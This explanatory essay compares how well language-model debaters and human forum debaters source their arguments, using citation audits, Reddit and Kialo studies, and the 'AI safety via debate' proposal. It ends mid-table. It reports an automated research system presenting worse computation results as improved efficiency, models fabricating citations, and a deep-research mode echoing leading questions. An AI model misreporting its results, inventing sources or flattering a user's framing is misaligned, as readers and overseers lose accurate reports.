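# Can moderated debates between two language models produce better-sourced arguments than human forum debates?

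## What a moderated debate between two models is, and what "better-sourced" means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People now use these models to answer questions, search the web and write arguments. In a moderated debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question while a moderator, which may also be a model, sets and enforces the rules. Each debater's task is to attack the other's claims, whereas a person who asks one model a question gets a reply that no opponent has challenged.

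The human counterpart is the forum debate, a written, public argument that people carry on over hours or days. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, a user posts an opinion and invites others to change it. On Kialo, users arrange the arguments for and against a claim as a branching tree. Which kind of debate is better sourced depends heavily on what one counts, so a simple tally of links may not settle the question.

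### From motion to verdict

In a hypothetical debate, two models, called debaters, argue over whether a city should lower its default speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. The statement in dispute, that the city should do so, is called the motion. A coin toss decides which debater argues for the motion and which argues against it, whatever each would have answered if asked directly. The organisers may add retrieval, in which software looks up documents during the debate and passes them to the debaters. Without retrieval, the debaters write from what they learned in training.

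The debater for the motion opens with deaths and injuries and cites a hospital study. The debater against opens with bus timetables and doubts that drivers will obey the new signs. In a sequential format, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's turn; in a simultaneous format, both write each round without seeing the other's text. In the rebuttals, the debater against the motion calls it absurd to think every driver will obey, which its opponent never claimed. The moderator quotes what the opponent did write, asks for a reply to that, and asks for a source for the bus delays. In the closing round, the moderator strikes out a new argument. Then a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right or argued better.

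Real contests follow much the same format. Matsuda, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Ourselves Through Others*, had nine secondary-school students build debaters from a language model and a set of documents. A roulette wheel assigned the topic and sides just before each match. The models gave constructive speeches, cross-examined each other, and made rebuttals and closing arguments in about 20 minutes, and then three human judges voted for the winner. The judges considered technical completion and consistency of argument, with some credit for entertainment, but did not assess sourcing.

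In that contest, people did little besides give the verdict. In much of the research literature, one agent handles both the rules and the verdict. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a claim-checking system in which two debaters receive the same evidence and argue over whether a claim is true or false. An agent named the Moderator summarises each round, identifies the points of contention and ends the debate once the arguments stop changing, then issues the verdict and writes the justification. By contrast, the moderator agent in *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), a tool for deliberation between a person and several models, assigns roles, manages turns and keeps the exchange structured.

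DebateCV's Moderator both decides when to end the debate and rules on it, which makes it harder to isolate what moderation contributes. A wrong verdict could come from ending the debate too early or from misjudging a full one. He and colleagues traced part of the problem to poor judgment. They found that the debaters argued well, but the untrained Moderator struggled with complex claims and sometimes showed conformity bias.

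Separate moderators are also fairly rare. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 papers describing 151 ways of making models debate. A judge appears in 38.4% of these designs and a leader or moderator in 17.2%. Only 6.0% include a verifier, an agent that checks whether statements are correct, and some designs give one agent several of these roles. Most of this research uses debate to get better answers to questions in general knowledge, mathematics or logic, and the quality of the argument for human readers is a secondary concern.

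### Where the idea came from

IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a human champion live. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe a format with 15 minutes of preparation followed by alternating speeches, in which each side speaks for four, four and then two minutes. The moderator's role was to introduce the motion. At the public debut in February 2019, the system argued against Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion, over whether to subsidise preschool.

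Project Debater, which was not a language model in today's sense, searched some 400 million newspaper articles for sentences bearing on the motion. It also drew on a store of general arguments that people had written or edited. Its designers defined evidence as a sentence that supports or contests the motion and is more than a statement of belief. Material mined from the articles made up about 42% of its speeches on 78 test motions. A good part of what it argued therefore had a source article, which nobody can assume of text that a model writes from training alone.

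A second line of work started from a worry about how people could judge the output of a system that knows more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game with no moderator. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The judge might be told to favour the agent "who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each agent only for winning.

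Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to know about the passport beforehand, because Alice has every incentive to mention it. The scheme rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated that claim as an empirical matter, and experiments on judges' accuracy have since tested it. They also noted that when agents reveal pieces of a document too large for the judge to read, the debate works only if those pieces cannot be faked, a condition that bears directly on sources.

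Hobbyists have since built versions for general readers. In BotBicker, two models argue randomly assigned sides of a controversial proposition. The user votes, reads both cases and votes again before learning which model took which side. Its developer complained that content often presents the strongest fair statement of one view and a distorted or weakened version of the other. BotBicker gives each view its own advocate to try to avoid this. The developer also hoped to rank models by how often they change minds, and admitted that the output could be verbose and rhetorical.

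### Five measures of sourcing

All five measures are based on fact-checkable claims, which are statements of fact that someone could check against outside evidence, such as "injuries fell by a fifth after the change." Value judgments such as "streets should belong to people" do not count.

The simplest measure of sourcing is the citation rate, the share of fact-checkable claims for which the writer gives a source. Anyone can compute it without opening a link, so a writer can raise it by attaching links to every claim, whether or not they support it.

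A source is of good quality if a careful reader would rely on it for the particular claim it is cited to support. He et al. describe a leading single-model system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because it relied on a figure of 36% from 2008. The older source was real and did give that figure, but it was too old to settle a claim about the present, and the system had also retrieved a newer source that confirmed the 52%.

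Better-sourced also means that the cited documents exist, since models sometimes fabricate citations. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations from models that could search biomedical databases and found that only 0.7% did not lead to a real record. The rate varies widely with the setting. Jeong contrasts this result with a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were fabricated.

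A source can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. In Jeong's audit, 15.9% of the citations that led to a paper did not support the claim, or 10.6% when a model from a different family did the grading. One model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 but gave the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text. A claim can therefore be true but badly sourced, so the share of unsupported claims is not the share of false ones.

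Support also comes in degrees. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators mark each citation as giving full, partial or no support. They also asked whether several pages cited together covered a statement that no single page covered. Their central measure, citation precision, is the proportion of citations that support the statements they are attached to. A response that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would support most of its statements, but its precision would be low because most of the citations would be irrelevant.

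Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turned this into a procedure. They split an answer into statements and recorded, for every pair of statement and source, whether the statement cites the source and whether the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of cited pairs that have support, and citation thoroughness is the share of supported pairs that the answer cites. In their example, the answer cites seven pairs, ten pairs have support, and four are both cited and supported, so accuracy is 57% and thoroughness is 40%.

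The choice of denominator greatly affects the result. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recorded a citation accuracy of 72.3% for YouChat's deep-research mode, which searches the web and writes a long report, but 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. A model filled in the support grid, and its labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks), so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

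The last measure, omission, is whether the writer leaves out evidence that points the other way, and it is the hardest to take. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lists "contradiction transparency" among the properties that make a research report auditable, along with how many claims have evidence attached and how sound those links are. One of its examples is a paper by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The system's task was to reduce the computation used in training without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the paper still presented the result as improved efficiency, citing the accuracy figures. Checking those figures one by one would not reveal the problem.

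Debate complicates this measure because debaters are instructed to leave out the other side's evidence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it lacks statements for or lacks statements against, and they found that most answers from the deep-research systems they audited were one-sided. A single debater's turn would nearly always fail this test too, while two opposing turns together would nearly always pass, even if both ignored the best study on the subject. A fair test has to measure whether the important contrary evidence came up anywhere in the exchange. The 2018 game doesn't guarantee that it will, because Irving and colleagues expected strong players to follow a single line of argument and leave the rest unsaid.

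### Why persuasiveness is not one of them

Debates traditionally end in a vote, which is easy to collect. At Project Debater's debut, the winner was the side that won over more of the audience. Before the speeches, 79% favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them, so the machine, arguing in favour, could win over at most 21% of the audience, while its opponent, Natarajan, could win over up to 87%. Slonim and colleagues acknowledged this imbalance and added that personal opinion affects such votes in ways that are hard to control. Even a balanced audience would be voting on the motion without having checked the newspaper articles behind the arguments, so the vote wouldn't measure how well the arguments were sourced.

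Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, measured the gap between seeming persuasive and arguing well. They generated 192 debates between people and models on a UK political topic and collected 9,702 pairwise judgments from crowdworkers. Models dominated the ranking based on those judgments, but they did substantially worse under a formal theory of argument that determines a logical winner, and humans stayed competitive. Adding retrieval widened the gap. Winning logically is not the same as sourcing well, but the result is a reason not to infer any kind of quality from an audience's preference.

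Citations can make an answer more appealing even when they are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025), which analysed users' votes between answers from models with web search, found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). By contrast, users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers less when the citations were random, and trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges favoured diverse citations but fewer of them, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Readers' preferences therefore reflect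 the quality of sourcing in some settings and hardly at all in others, so they are a poor substitute for checking the cited sources.

### The speed-limit debate, counted

In the debate on the invented motion, the model arguing for the lower limit makes ten fact-checkable claims in one turn and cites a source for six of them. Four of the sources exist and support the claims, one is a council report that does not exist, and one is a real study of motorways that has no bearing on city streets. On a forum, a resident arguing the same side makes three claims and links one of them to the city's own trial of the lower limit, which supports the claim.

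| What one counts | Model's turn | Forum comment | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a citation | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | Model |
| Citations whose source exists | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | Comment |
| Citations that hold up | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | Comment |
| Supported claims, as a share of all claims | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | Model |
| Supported claims, as a count | 4 | 1 | Model |
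| Unsupported claims, as a count | 6 | 2 | Comment |

The lead of 40% to 33% is fragile because the comment makes only three claims. One more good link would have put the comment ahead, 67% to 40%. A reliable comparison needs many turns and many comments.

The two counts in the bottom rows depend mostly on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a turn. At the same rates, 30 claims from the model would include 12 supported and 18 unsupported, compared with 10 and 20 from the forum, so the model would be slightly ahead on both counts. However, someone reading a single model turn still sees six unsupported claims, compared with two in a single forum comment.

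The table covers neither quality nor omission, and either could reverse its result. Suppose the city's trial found a much smaller fall in injuries than the studies the model cites. The resident has then given readers the most relevant document, which the model left out despite making four times as many supported claims. If the opposing debater brings up the trial in rebuttal, that repairs the omission in the debate as a whole, but not in the model's turn.

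Which row matters most depends on whether the reader opens the links. Opening all of the model's links turns up four usable sources and two that don't support their claims. A reader who doesn't open them has to take all ten claims on trust, including six that are unsupported, and two of those six look checked because they carry a citation.

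## How people use sources in forum debates

In the invented speed-limit debate, the resident's comment included one link. Most comments on real forums include none, though the share with links varies widely, even between communities on the same website. Those communities have different rules about what someone who makes a claim must do.

### Three communities on one site

Reddit consists of many separate forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. In *[citation needed]* (2024), McKay, Makri and Buchanan compared three of them. Users of r/DebunkThis submit doubtful claims for others to examine, users of r/Conspiracy discuss and develop conspiracy theories, and r/ChangeMyView is for people willing to reconsider an opinion. In 2022 the researchers copied the 50 most active threads from each forum, because visitors see those threads by default. They then used a program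 to find every message with a link, an image or a passage set off with Reddit's quoting tool. The counts include both opening posts and replies.

| | r/DebunkThis | r/Conspiracy | r/ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on evidence | Opening post must state a claim and give at least one source | No call for verifiable information | Evidence allowed but not required |
| Messages with a link | 33.1% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
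| Messages with a quotation | 26% | 3% | 22% |

On these figures, people link less often on r/ChangeMyView than on a forum for conspiracy theories. But many r/ChangeMyView threads concern moral questions, and a message about whether a lie can be kind may contain no fact-checkable claim. McKay and colleagues measured the share of messages that contain a link, so their 4.7% can't be compared directly with the share of a model's claims that carry a citation.

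The quotation figures need even more care because most of the quotations repeat another user's words from the same thread. These quotations show exactly what the writer is answering, but they give no outside support for a fact. When users quoted supposed facts, all but two of the quotations lacked an authoritative source. One r/Conspiracy user quoted another's false claim that a British prime minister who resigns picks the successor. Quotations that readers could trace to an authoritative source came almost entirely from r/DebunkThis.

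All three forums run on the same software, with the same linking and quoting tools, so McKay and colleagues attribute the differences to community norms, meaning the written rules and the unwritten expectations of regular users. A comparison between Reddit and Wikipedia would mix the effects of rules and software.

That is a reasonable reading, but the forums differ in more than their norms. People who enjoy checking claims presumably seek out r/DebunkThis, and every thread there starts from a claim that someone can check. A cleaner test would change the rule on one forum and keep its members and topics the same. The r/DebunkThis rule applies only to the person who opens a thread, so it cannot directly explain the links in replies, which must come from habit, expectation or the topic.

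The other available figures also vary by community. McKay and colleagues cite an earlier study of a political discussion on Reddit, where fewer than 7% of posts linked to outside evidence and 20% argued from hypothetical situations. They give a figure of 44% for education-focused communities.

### What the links are for

The researchers read 60 links from each forum in context to see how people used them. News articles were the most common type, with 21 of the 60 on r/Conspiracy and 18 on r/ChangeMyView. Wiki articles made up a tenth of the links on r/Conspiracy and a fifth on r/ChangeMyView.

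Almost half of the r/ChangeMyView links supplied numerical data. To argue with someone who opposed gun restrictions, one user linked to a news article on the fall in deaths under the federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004. On r/DebunkThis, users also linked to background information, and all six links used to attack the credibility of someone else's source were posted there. One user posted a Christian Broadcasting Network article claiming that a US bill legalised infanticide, and another replied with a media-rating site's report that the network had low credibility.

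People on r/Conspiracy cited sources too, and often appealed to authority, but the sources frequently failed to support the claim, a problem that a citation rate would not show. One user cited OpenVAERS, a site that presents official US reports of health problems after vaccination, to argue that side effects were more common and more dangerous than another user had stated. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose data the site uses, warns that a report does not mean the vaccine caused the problem, so the reports could not establish the claim. Another user linked to a news article that left out a study's finding that the risk of heart inflammation was extremely low in both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

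McKay and colleagues judged that users of r/DebunkThis and r/ChangeMyView usually gave accurate data from authoritative sources. This is encouraging for the forums, but the researchers read only 60 links from each and reported no percentage, so the result is hard to compare with Jeong's audit of models' citations.

### Fourteen years of climate links

Cornale, Tizzani and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Science in the Climate Change Discussions on Reddit*, studied what kinds of sites people link to in a much larger collection of 1.3 million opening posts and 20.3 million comments from 2009 to 2022. They could classify 69.5% of the links in posts and 55.2% of those in comments. The percentages below are shares of links, so they do not show how often people link.

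| Type of site | Links in opening posts | Links in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 30.2% | 15.9% |
| Scientific | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Wikipedia and related projects | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Government | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Unreliable (overlaps with other types) | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Scientific, Wikipedia-related and government sites make up 21% of the links in comments but under 5% of those in opening posts. People often seem to open a thread with a news story and turn to reference material once they are arguing about it. Comments are more like a debater's turn than opening posts are, so the right-hand column is the better human baseline. The share of scientific links has grown over the past decade.

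An unreliable link in an opening post does not appear to prompt more scientific links in the replies. When an opening post linked to an unreliable site, 5% of the links in direct replies were to scientific sites, compared with 6.5% of links in comments generally, and replies were more likely to link to another unreliable site. When the opening post linked to a scientific site, 26% of the links in direct replies were also scientific.

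Part of the gap between 26% and 5% probably reflects where the posts appear. Scientific sites account for 15.4% of the climate links on r/science and 3.5% on r/politics, so a scientific post is more likely to appear among people who cite science anyway. The 5% also leaves out people who refute a bad source in their own words or with a government page. It is therefore stronger evidence that scientific rebuttals with links are rare than that unreliable posts go unchallenged.

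Cornale and colleagues classified sites but did not check whether each page supported the comment that cited it. On r/climateskeptics, a forum for questioning climate-related environmentalism, 9.4% of the links in comments led to scientific sites, which is above the average for comments in the whole collection. The percentage does not show whether those users represented the research accurately. Three of the ten accounts that posted the most scientific links were openly automated, so even a baseline from before modern chatbots includes some machine sourcing.

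### The rules and rewards of r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, the person who opens a thread must explain their opinion in at least 500 characters and then reply to challengers within three hours. *What Gets Echoed?* (2019) quotes a rule that anyone who replies directly to the opening post must challenge at least one aspect of the view or ask a clarifying question. Moderators enforce these rules and also discourage low-effort contributions. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a post that consists of a single link with no argument. Although such a post breaks the rules, they don't require arguments to cite sources.

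The forum rewards persuasive comments with a delta (Δ). When a comment changes an opening poster's view, the poster replies to it with the symbol and explains what changed. An automated account called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The change may be small. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modified views and from concessions, in which the poster grants a good point but keeps the opinion. A delta is one person's report that a comment influenced their view, and nobody has to check the facts before giving it.

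Deltas are rare. People awarded 11,643 of them across 1,017,724 comments, a rate of about 1.1%, in the threads from January 2013 to August 2015 that *ARGUS* (2026) uses. In *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, Na and DeDeo (2022) found a similar rate of roughly 1% among 5.8 million replies.

In a study of forum debates by Tan and colleagues, successful arguments contained more links than unsuccessful ones. The researchers compared 3,456 pairs, each matching a successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one from the same thread that used similar words. Longer replies win more often and have more room for links, so the researchers also cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, and links were still associated with success. The association was stronger for ordinary .com addresses than for PDF files or university sites, though an association is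 harder to detect when a type of link is rare.

Tan and colleagues do not claim that the links changed people's minds. Someone who takes the trouble to find a source may also choose better arguments and explain them more clearly, which could account for the change instead. According to *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022), Priniski and Horne (2018) found that factual evidence helped to change minds on the same forum. People offered it more often on social and moral questions, but it was no more effective there than elsewhere.

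Arguments with no source can also win. In a thread about speed limits that Tan and colleagues reproduce, the opening poster thinks drivers should choose their own speed if they are not reckless. One challenger asks who decides what counts as reckless and how insurers would assign fault. Another describes coming up fast behind a car doing 40 miles an hour on a road where everyone else is doing 65. Neither challenger cited a source, and the second won the delta.

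Na and DeDeo sorted arguments by their characteristic phrases and found that personal and anecdotal ones were the most common. These arguments, along with those about causes and examples, were also among the most likely to earn a delta. But users who succeeded repeatedly argued differently. Among people with at least 20 comments, those who argued impersonally and concretely were 32% more likely than the norm to earn deltas, while those who argued personally and abstractly were 28% less likely.

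Replying early also helps. In r/ChangeMyView threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early challengers did better even among first-time participants, so the advantage does not come only from regular users who watch for new threads. Finding and reading a good source takes time, so a challenger who does this may reply too late to benefit from it. A model that can search during its turn does not face this time pressure.

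### Kialo's argument trees

On Kialo, which launched in 2017, users add pro and con claims in two columns beneath a thesis, and each claim can have its own pros and cons. A claim must make a self-contained point in fewer than 500 characters, and it can link to an outside source. In July 2023 the site reported more than 18,000 public debates and 720,000 claims.

Every claim on Kialo also has a discussion tab, where users can ask for evidence, suggest more accurate wording or propose archiving the claim. A request for a source is attached to the claim itself, and a successful correction changes the text that the next reader sees, whereas on Reddit the request is just another reply that later readers may miss. The con column also gives users an obvious place to put contrary evidence, which should reduce omission if someone fills it.

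The Reddit percentages are not valid estimates for Kialo, because a Reddit message may be a joke, a question or a thank-you, while Kialo's rules exclude anything that does not make a point. Even if users of both sites sourced their factual claims equally often, the share of contributions with a link could be much higher on Kialo. For the same reason, a set of Kialo claims is probably a closer match for a model's debating turn than a random set of Reddit comments.

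### What a whole thread can offer

Forum users can draw on personal experience. According to a summary by Petruzzellis and colleagues, Öcal, Xiao and Park (2021) found that r/ChangeMyView users often gave it as evidence, especially on domestic politics and even when they claimed to be experts. In the speed-limit debate, a bus driver could report that buses on one route have run late since the new signs went up. If no document records this, a model with retrieval could not find it, and a model that claimed it as its own experience would be making that up.

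Measures of sourcing count the bus driver's statement about the timetable as an unsourced claim because it is fact-checkable and has no citation. This is partly fair, since most people on Reddit are anonymous and readers cannot tell a bus driver from someone pretending to be one. But a forum that scores poorly on citations could still contain information that a better-cited one lacks.

A thread can also draw on many people. Tan and colleagues found that opening posters were more likely to change their minds as the number of challengers rose, although each extra challenger added less beyond a certain point. A larger group seems more likely to help by producing a wider range of arguments, one of which suits the opening poster, than by outnumbering the poster. When several people joined the same line of argument, it succeeded less often than a line of the same length with one challenger.

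The choice of comment therefore matters in any comparison with models. Threads in *ARGUS* average about 50 comments. If 4.7% of those comments contained a link, as in McKay and colleagues' sample, a typical thread would have two or three comments with links. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different years and samples. Someone who picks one comment at random will most likely see no source, even though the whole thread probably contains a few.

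Judging a forum by its average comment therefore understates the sourcing that a patient reader would find, while judging it by its best comment overstates what a hurried reader would see. Comparing a whole thread with a whole debate of similar length is fairer. Researchers often use delta-winning comments as the forum's best. *What Gets Echoed?* found that these are longer than the average direct reply, but the opening poster chose them for being persuasive, which is only loosely linked to how well they are sourced.

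Threads also let users correct each other's sources. In a dispute on r/DebunkThis over whether the earth is flat, one user cited Merriam-Webster's definition of a sphere. Another user, who had no assigned role in checking sources, objected that a dictionary is not a mathematical reference. The objection was about whether the source suited that purpose, which an automatic check for broken links would miss.

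But correction requires someone to join the debate, and the climate data suggest that people with scientific links often don't. It can also fail to persuade the person it is aimed at. After five rounds of back-and-forth with the opening poster, a challenger had practically no chance of a delta, and none of the 129 challengers who made six or more replies won one. Those exchanges may still have helped other readers, whose views these counts don't include.

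### How much of the text is still human

A human baseline is useful only if people wrote it. The two link studies are fairly safe in this respect, since the climate collection ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, and the threads that McKay and colleagues copied in 2022 include discussions of that summer's news. Researchers who need certainty use older data. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses r/ChangeMyView comments from before 2016 because no language model could have written them, but its baseline is therefore more than ten years old.

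For later years, researchers must rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that before ChatGPT, a detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit texts, less than its false alarm rate. The share rose afterwards but stayed lower than on the publishing site Medium or the question-and-answer site Quora.

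*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) estimated the share of machine-written comments in 51 subreddits, including r/ChangeMyView, from 2022 to 2024. Discussion forums had the lowest levels of any type of community, with a monthly high of 1.28% on r/politics in September 2023. However, the researchers counted a comment only if the detector was at least 99% confident, and lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimated prevalence across Reddit. They also excluded short comments, which made up about three quarters of those collected.

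More recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Users of its browser extension agreed to share results for about a million posts they saw on five platforms over two months in 2026. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn’s Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now* reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies were human-written. But according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, roughly one in ten Reddit posts of more than 250 words was AI-generated, and opening posts were far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments below them. Pangram's chief executive thinks the figures are a lower bound, because people who install a detector probably avoid AI text more than most.

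Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, scored 223,775 comments from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025 for signs of machine writing. They found no extra rise in machine-written comments in advice communities compared with hobby communities. This comparison cancels out a detector's constant errors, but it would also cancel out any increase that the two groups shared. The result is therefore evidence that people are not handing over advice-giving in particular to models, but it doesn't establish what share of comments is machine-written overall.

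Even a small share of AI text can distort the measured rate of linking when that rate is low. Suppose that models write 2% of replies and, as an extreme case, that every one of those replies has a link. If people link in 4.7% of their messages, the measured share would be 6.6%, about two fifths higher. That increase is about as large as the difference between r/ChangeMyView and r/Conspiracy, though the actual effect is presumably smaller.

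The distortion would probably be worst among the longest and most factual comments, which researchers most want to use, because a sample of these would contain a disproportionate share of AI text. In the discussion forums that La Cava and colleagues studied, machine-written comments averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for human ones, and contained more of the language that people use to convey facts. People who post AI text don't always disclose it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts how University of Zurich researchers ran 34 covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025.

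The pages that people link to may be AI-written too. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language web pages and found that the share with signs of AI authorship in early 2026 ranged from 0.8% to 9.4%, depending on the type of domain. The analysis used a version of Pangram's detector, so it is not a fully independent check on the browser data.

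Language models also use forum comments as sources. OpenAI and Alphabet pay for access to Reddit's discussions, and chatbots often cite the site. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands posting disguised advertisements there so that chatbots will mention their products. A model that cites a Reddit thread in a debate as evidence of what ordinary people think may therefore be citing an advertisement.

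## How model debaters find and cite evidence

People who link to a page in a forum comment have usually opened it. A language model can write a complete reference, with an author, year and web address, without opening anything, because it learned from many references and can produce similar text. A debater with retrieval can do better, but only if every step goes right: forming a query, retrieving documents, choosing a passage, writing a claim that the passage supports, and attaching the right source.

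### From query to citation

In the speed-limit debate, the model arguing for 30 kilometres an hour needs evidence on injuries. It could search for "effect of 30 km/h limits on injuries" or for "30 km/h limits save lives", and the second, slanted query will probably return more campaign pages. Having a side to defend gives the model more reason to use the slanted wording. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked GPT-5's deep-research mode leading questions, using pro and con versions of the same question. Each time, it gave a one-sided answer that agreed with the wording. They varied the user's question, not the search query, so this is only indirect evidence about how debaters search.

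Retrieval can return a genuine page from the wrong date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions taken from Thai court decisions. In one case from 2014, a woman died with no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law then in force did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text cites the correct section of the correct act but wrongly answers that the sister can inherit.

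Across the test, models scored 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale when they read the current text of a law that had since been amended, and 0.79 points lower when the law was no longer in the statute book. The problem barely showed up in a check of whether models had cited the right section numbers. The outdated figure for Nigeria's urban population, described earlier, was the opposite error, because that claim was about the present and needed the newest page.

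Models also choose sources poorly, and sometimes cite most of what they are shown. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes a pilot in which models saw 30 papers, could cite as many as they liked, and cited between 22 and 27. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search expert-written questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Reddit pages made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations and less than 1% of the other two models'. A debater built on GPT-5.1 might therefore quote the kind of forum comments it is supposed to improve on.

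Most errors seem to enter when a model combines several documents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems in which some agents search and take notes and another assembles the final report. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in single-document summaries had errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for summaries covering all the documents found for a query and 70.8% for the research notes written from those summaries. AI-Q uses a small model for note-taking, which may account for part of the 70.8%.

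Passages copied word for word had errors much less often, in 3.8% of cases in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. Those errors came from lost context, as when an excerpt leaves out the sentence that qualifies it. A debater may have a reason to quote selectively in this way.

The last step is citing the source. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements with no support in its notes. In the rest, it relied on notes that had no source, dropped a citation, or kept only some of the sources a sentence needed. When the researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it raw excerpts instead of notes, the share of claims with a supporting citation rose by only about five percentage points.

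A model may also write a claim first and look for a source afterwards. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) cites a finding by Dassen and colleagues that up to 57% of citations in systems with retrieval were added this way. Such a citation can still be correct, even though the model didn't base the claim on the source.

Some model debaters use retrieved evidence without citing it. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition for debating systems with retrieval, prompts its model to argue only from the evidence it receives, in 60 words or fewer, and to leave out specific citations. The reader therefore sees no citations, even though every claim may have a source in the database.

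### Writing from memory and writing from search

In 2023 a court penalised a New York lawyer for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The strongest current models rarely invent citations, at least to statutes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 33 models answer questions without a search tool and checked every section of law they cited. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940. But 53.0% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, did not exist.

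A model debater probably cites some kinds of sources more accurately than others. Statutes are public, numbered and widely reproduced, so the same section may appear many times in a model's training data. A particular council's report on bus delays is much less likely to appear there.

Search raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models. The gain was small for models that already answered legal questions well without it. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 7.40 to 7.78 out of ten, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 3.79 to 6.39. Of the six models that did worse with search, four never used it, one used it on about a third of the questions, and one searched but could not use what it found. Giving a debater a search tool therefore does not guarantee that it will look anything up.

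A model can also search and still write references from memory. In Jeong's biomedical audit, 99.8% of the identifiers that DeepSeek-V4 cited were real, compared with 84.7% for GLM-5.1. Most of the identifiers GLM-5.1 made up were clinical trial registration numbers, which it supplied from training. Restricting a model to a list of documents nearly removes the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, models had to choose from papers they were given, and on average no more than 1.2% of any model's citations failed to match one of those papers.

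Retrieval may make debate speeches more accurate. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that builds its speeches from retrieved arguments, outperformed strong language-model baselines on factual accuracy in tests on a collection of debates. But this comparison with other models doesn't show how it would do against people.

### How often citations fail

The figures below come from recent audits of models answering questions or writing reports. None of the systems was taking part in a debate.

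| Audit | Task | Failure counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thai legal questions, from memory | Section of law does not exist | 0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 53.0% (Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) |
| Rao and colleagues | Research questions, with web search | Web address probably never existed | 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research) |
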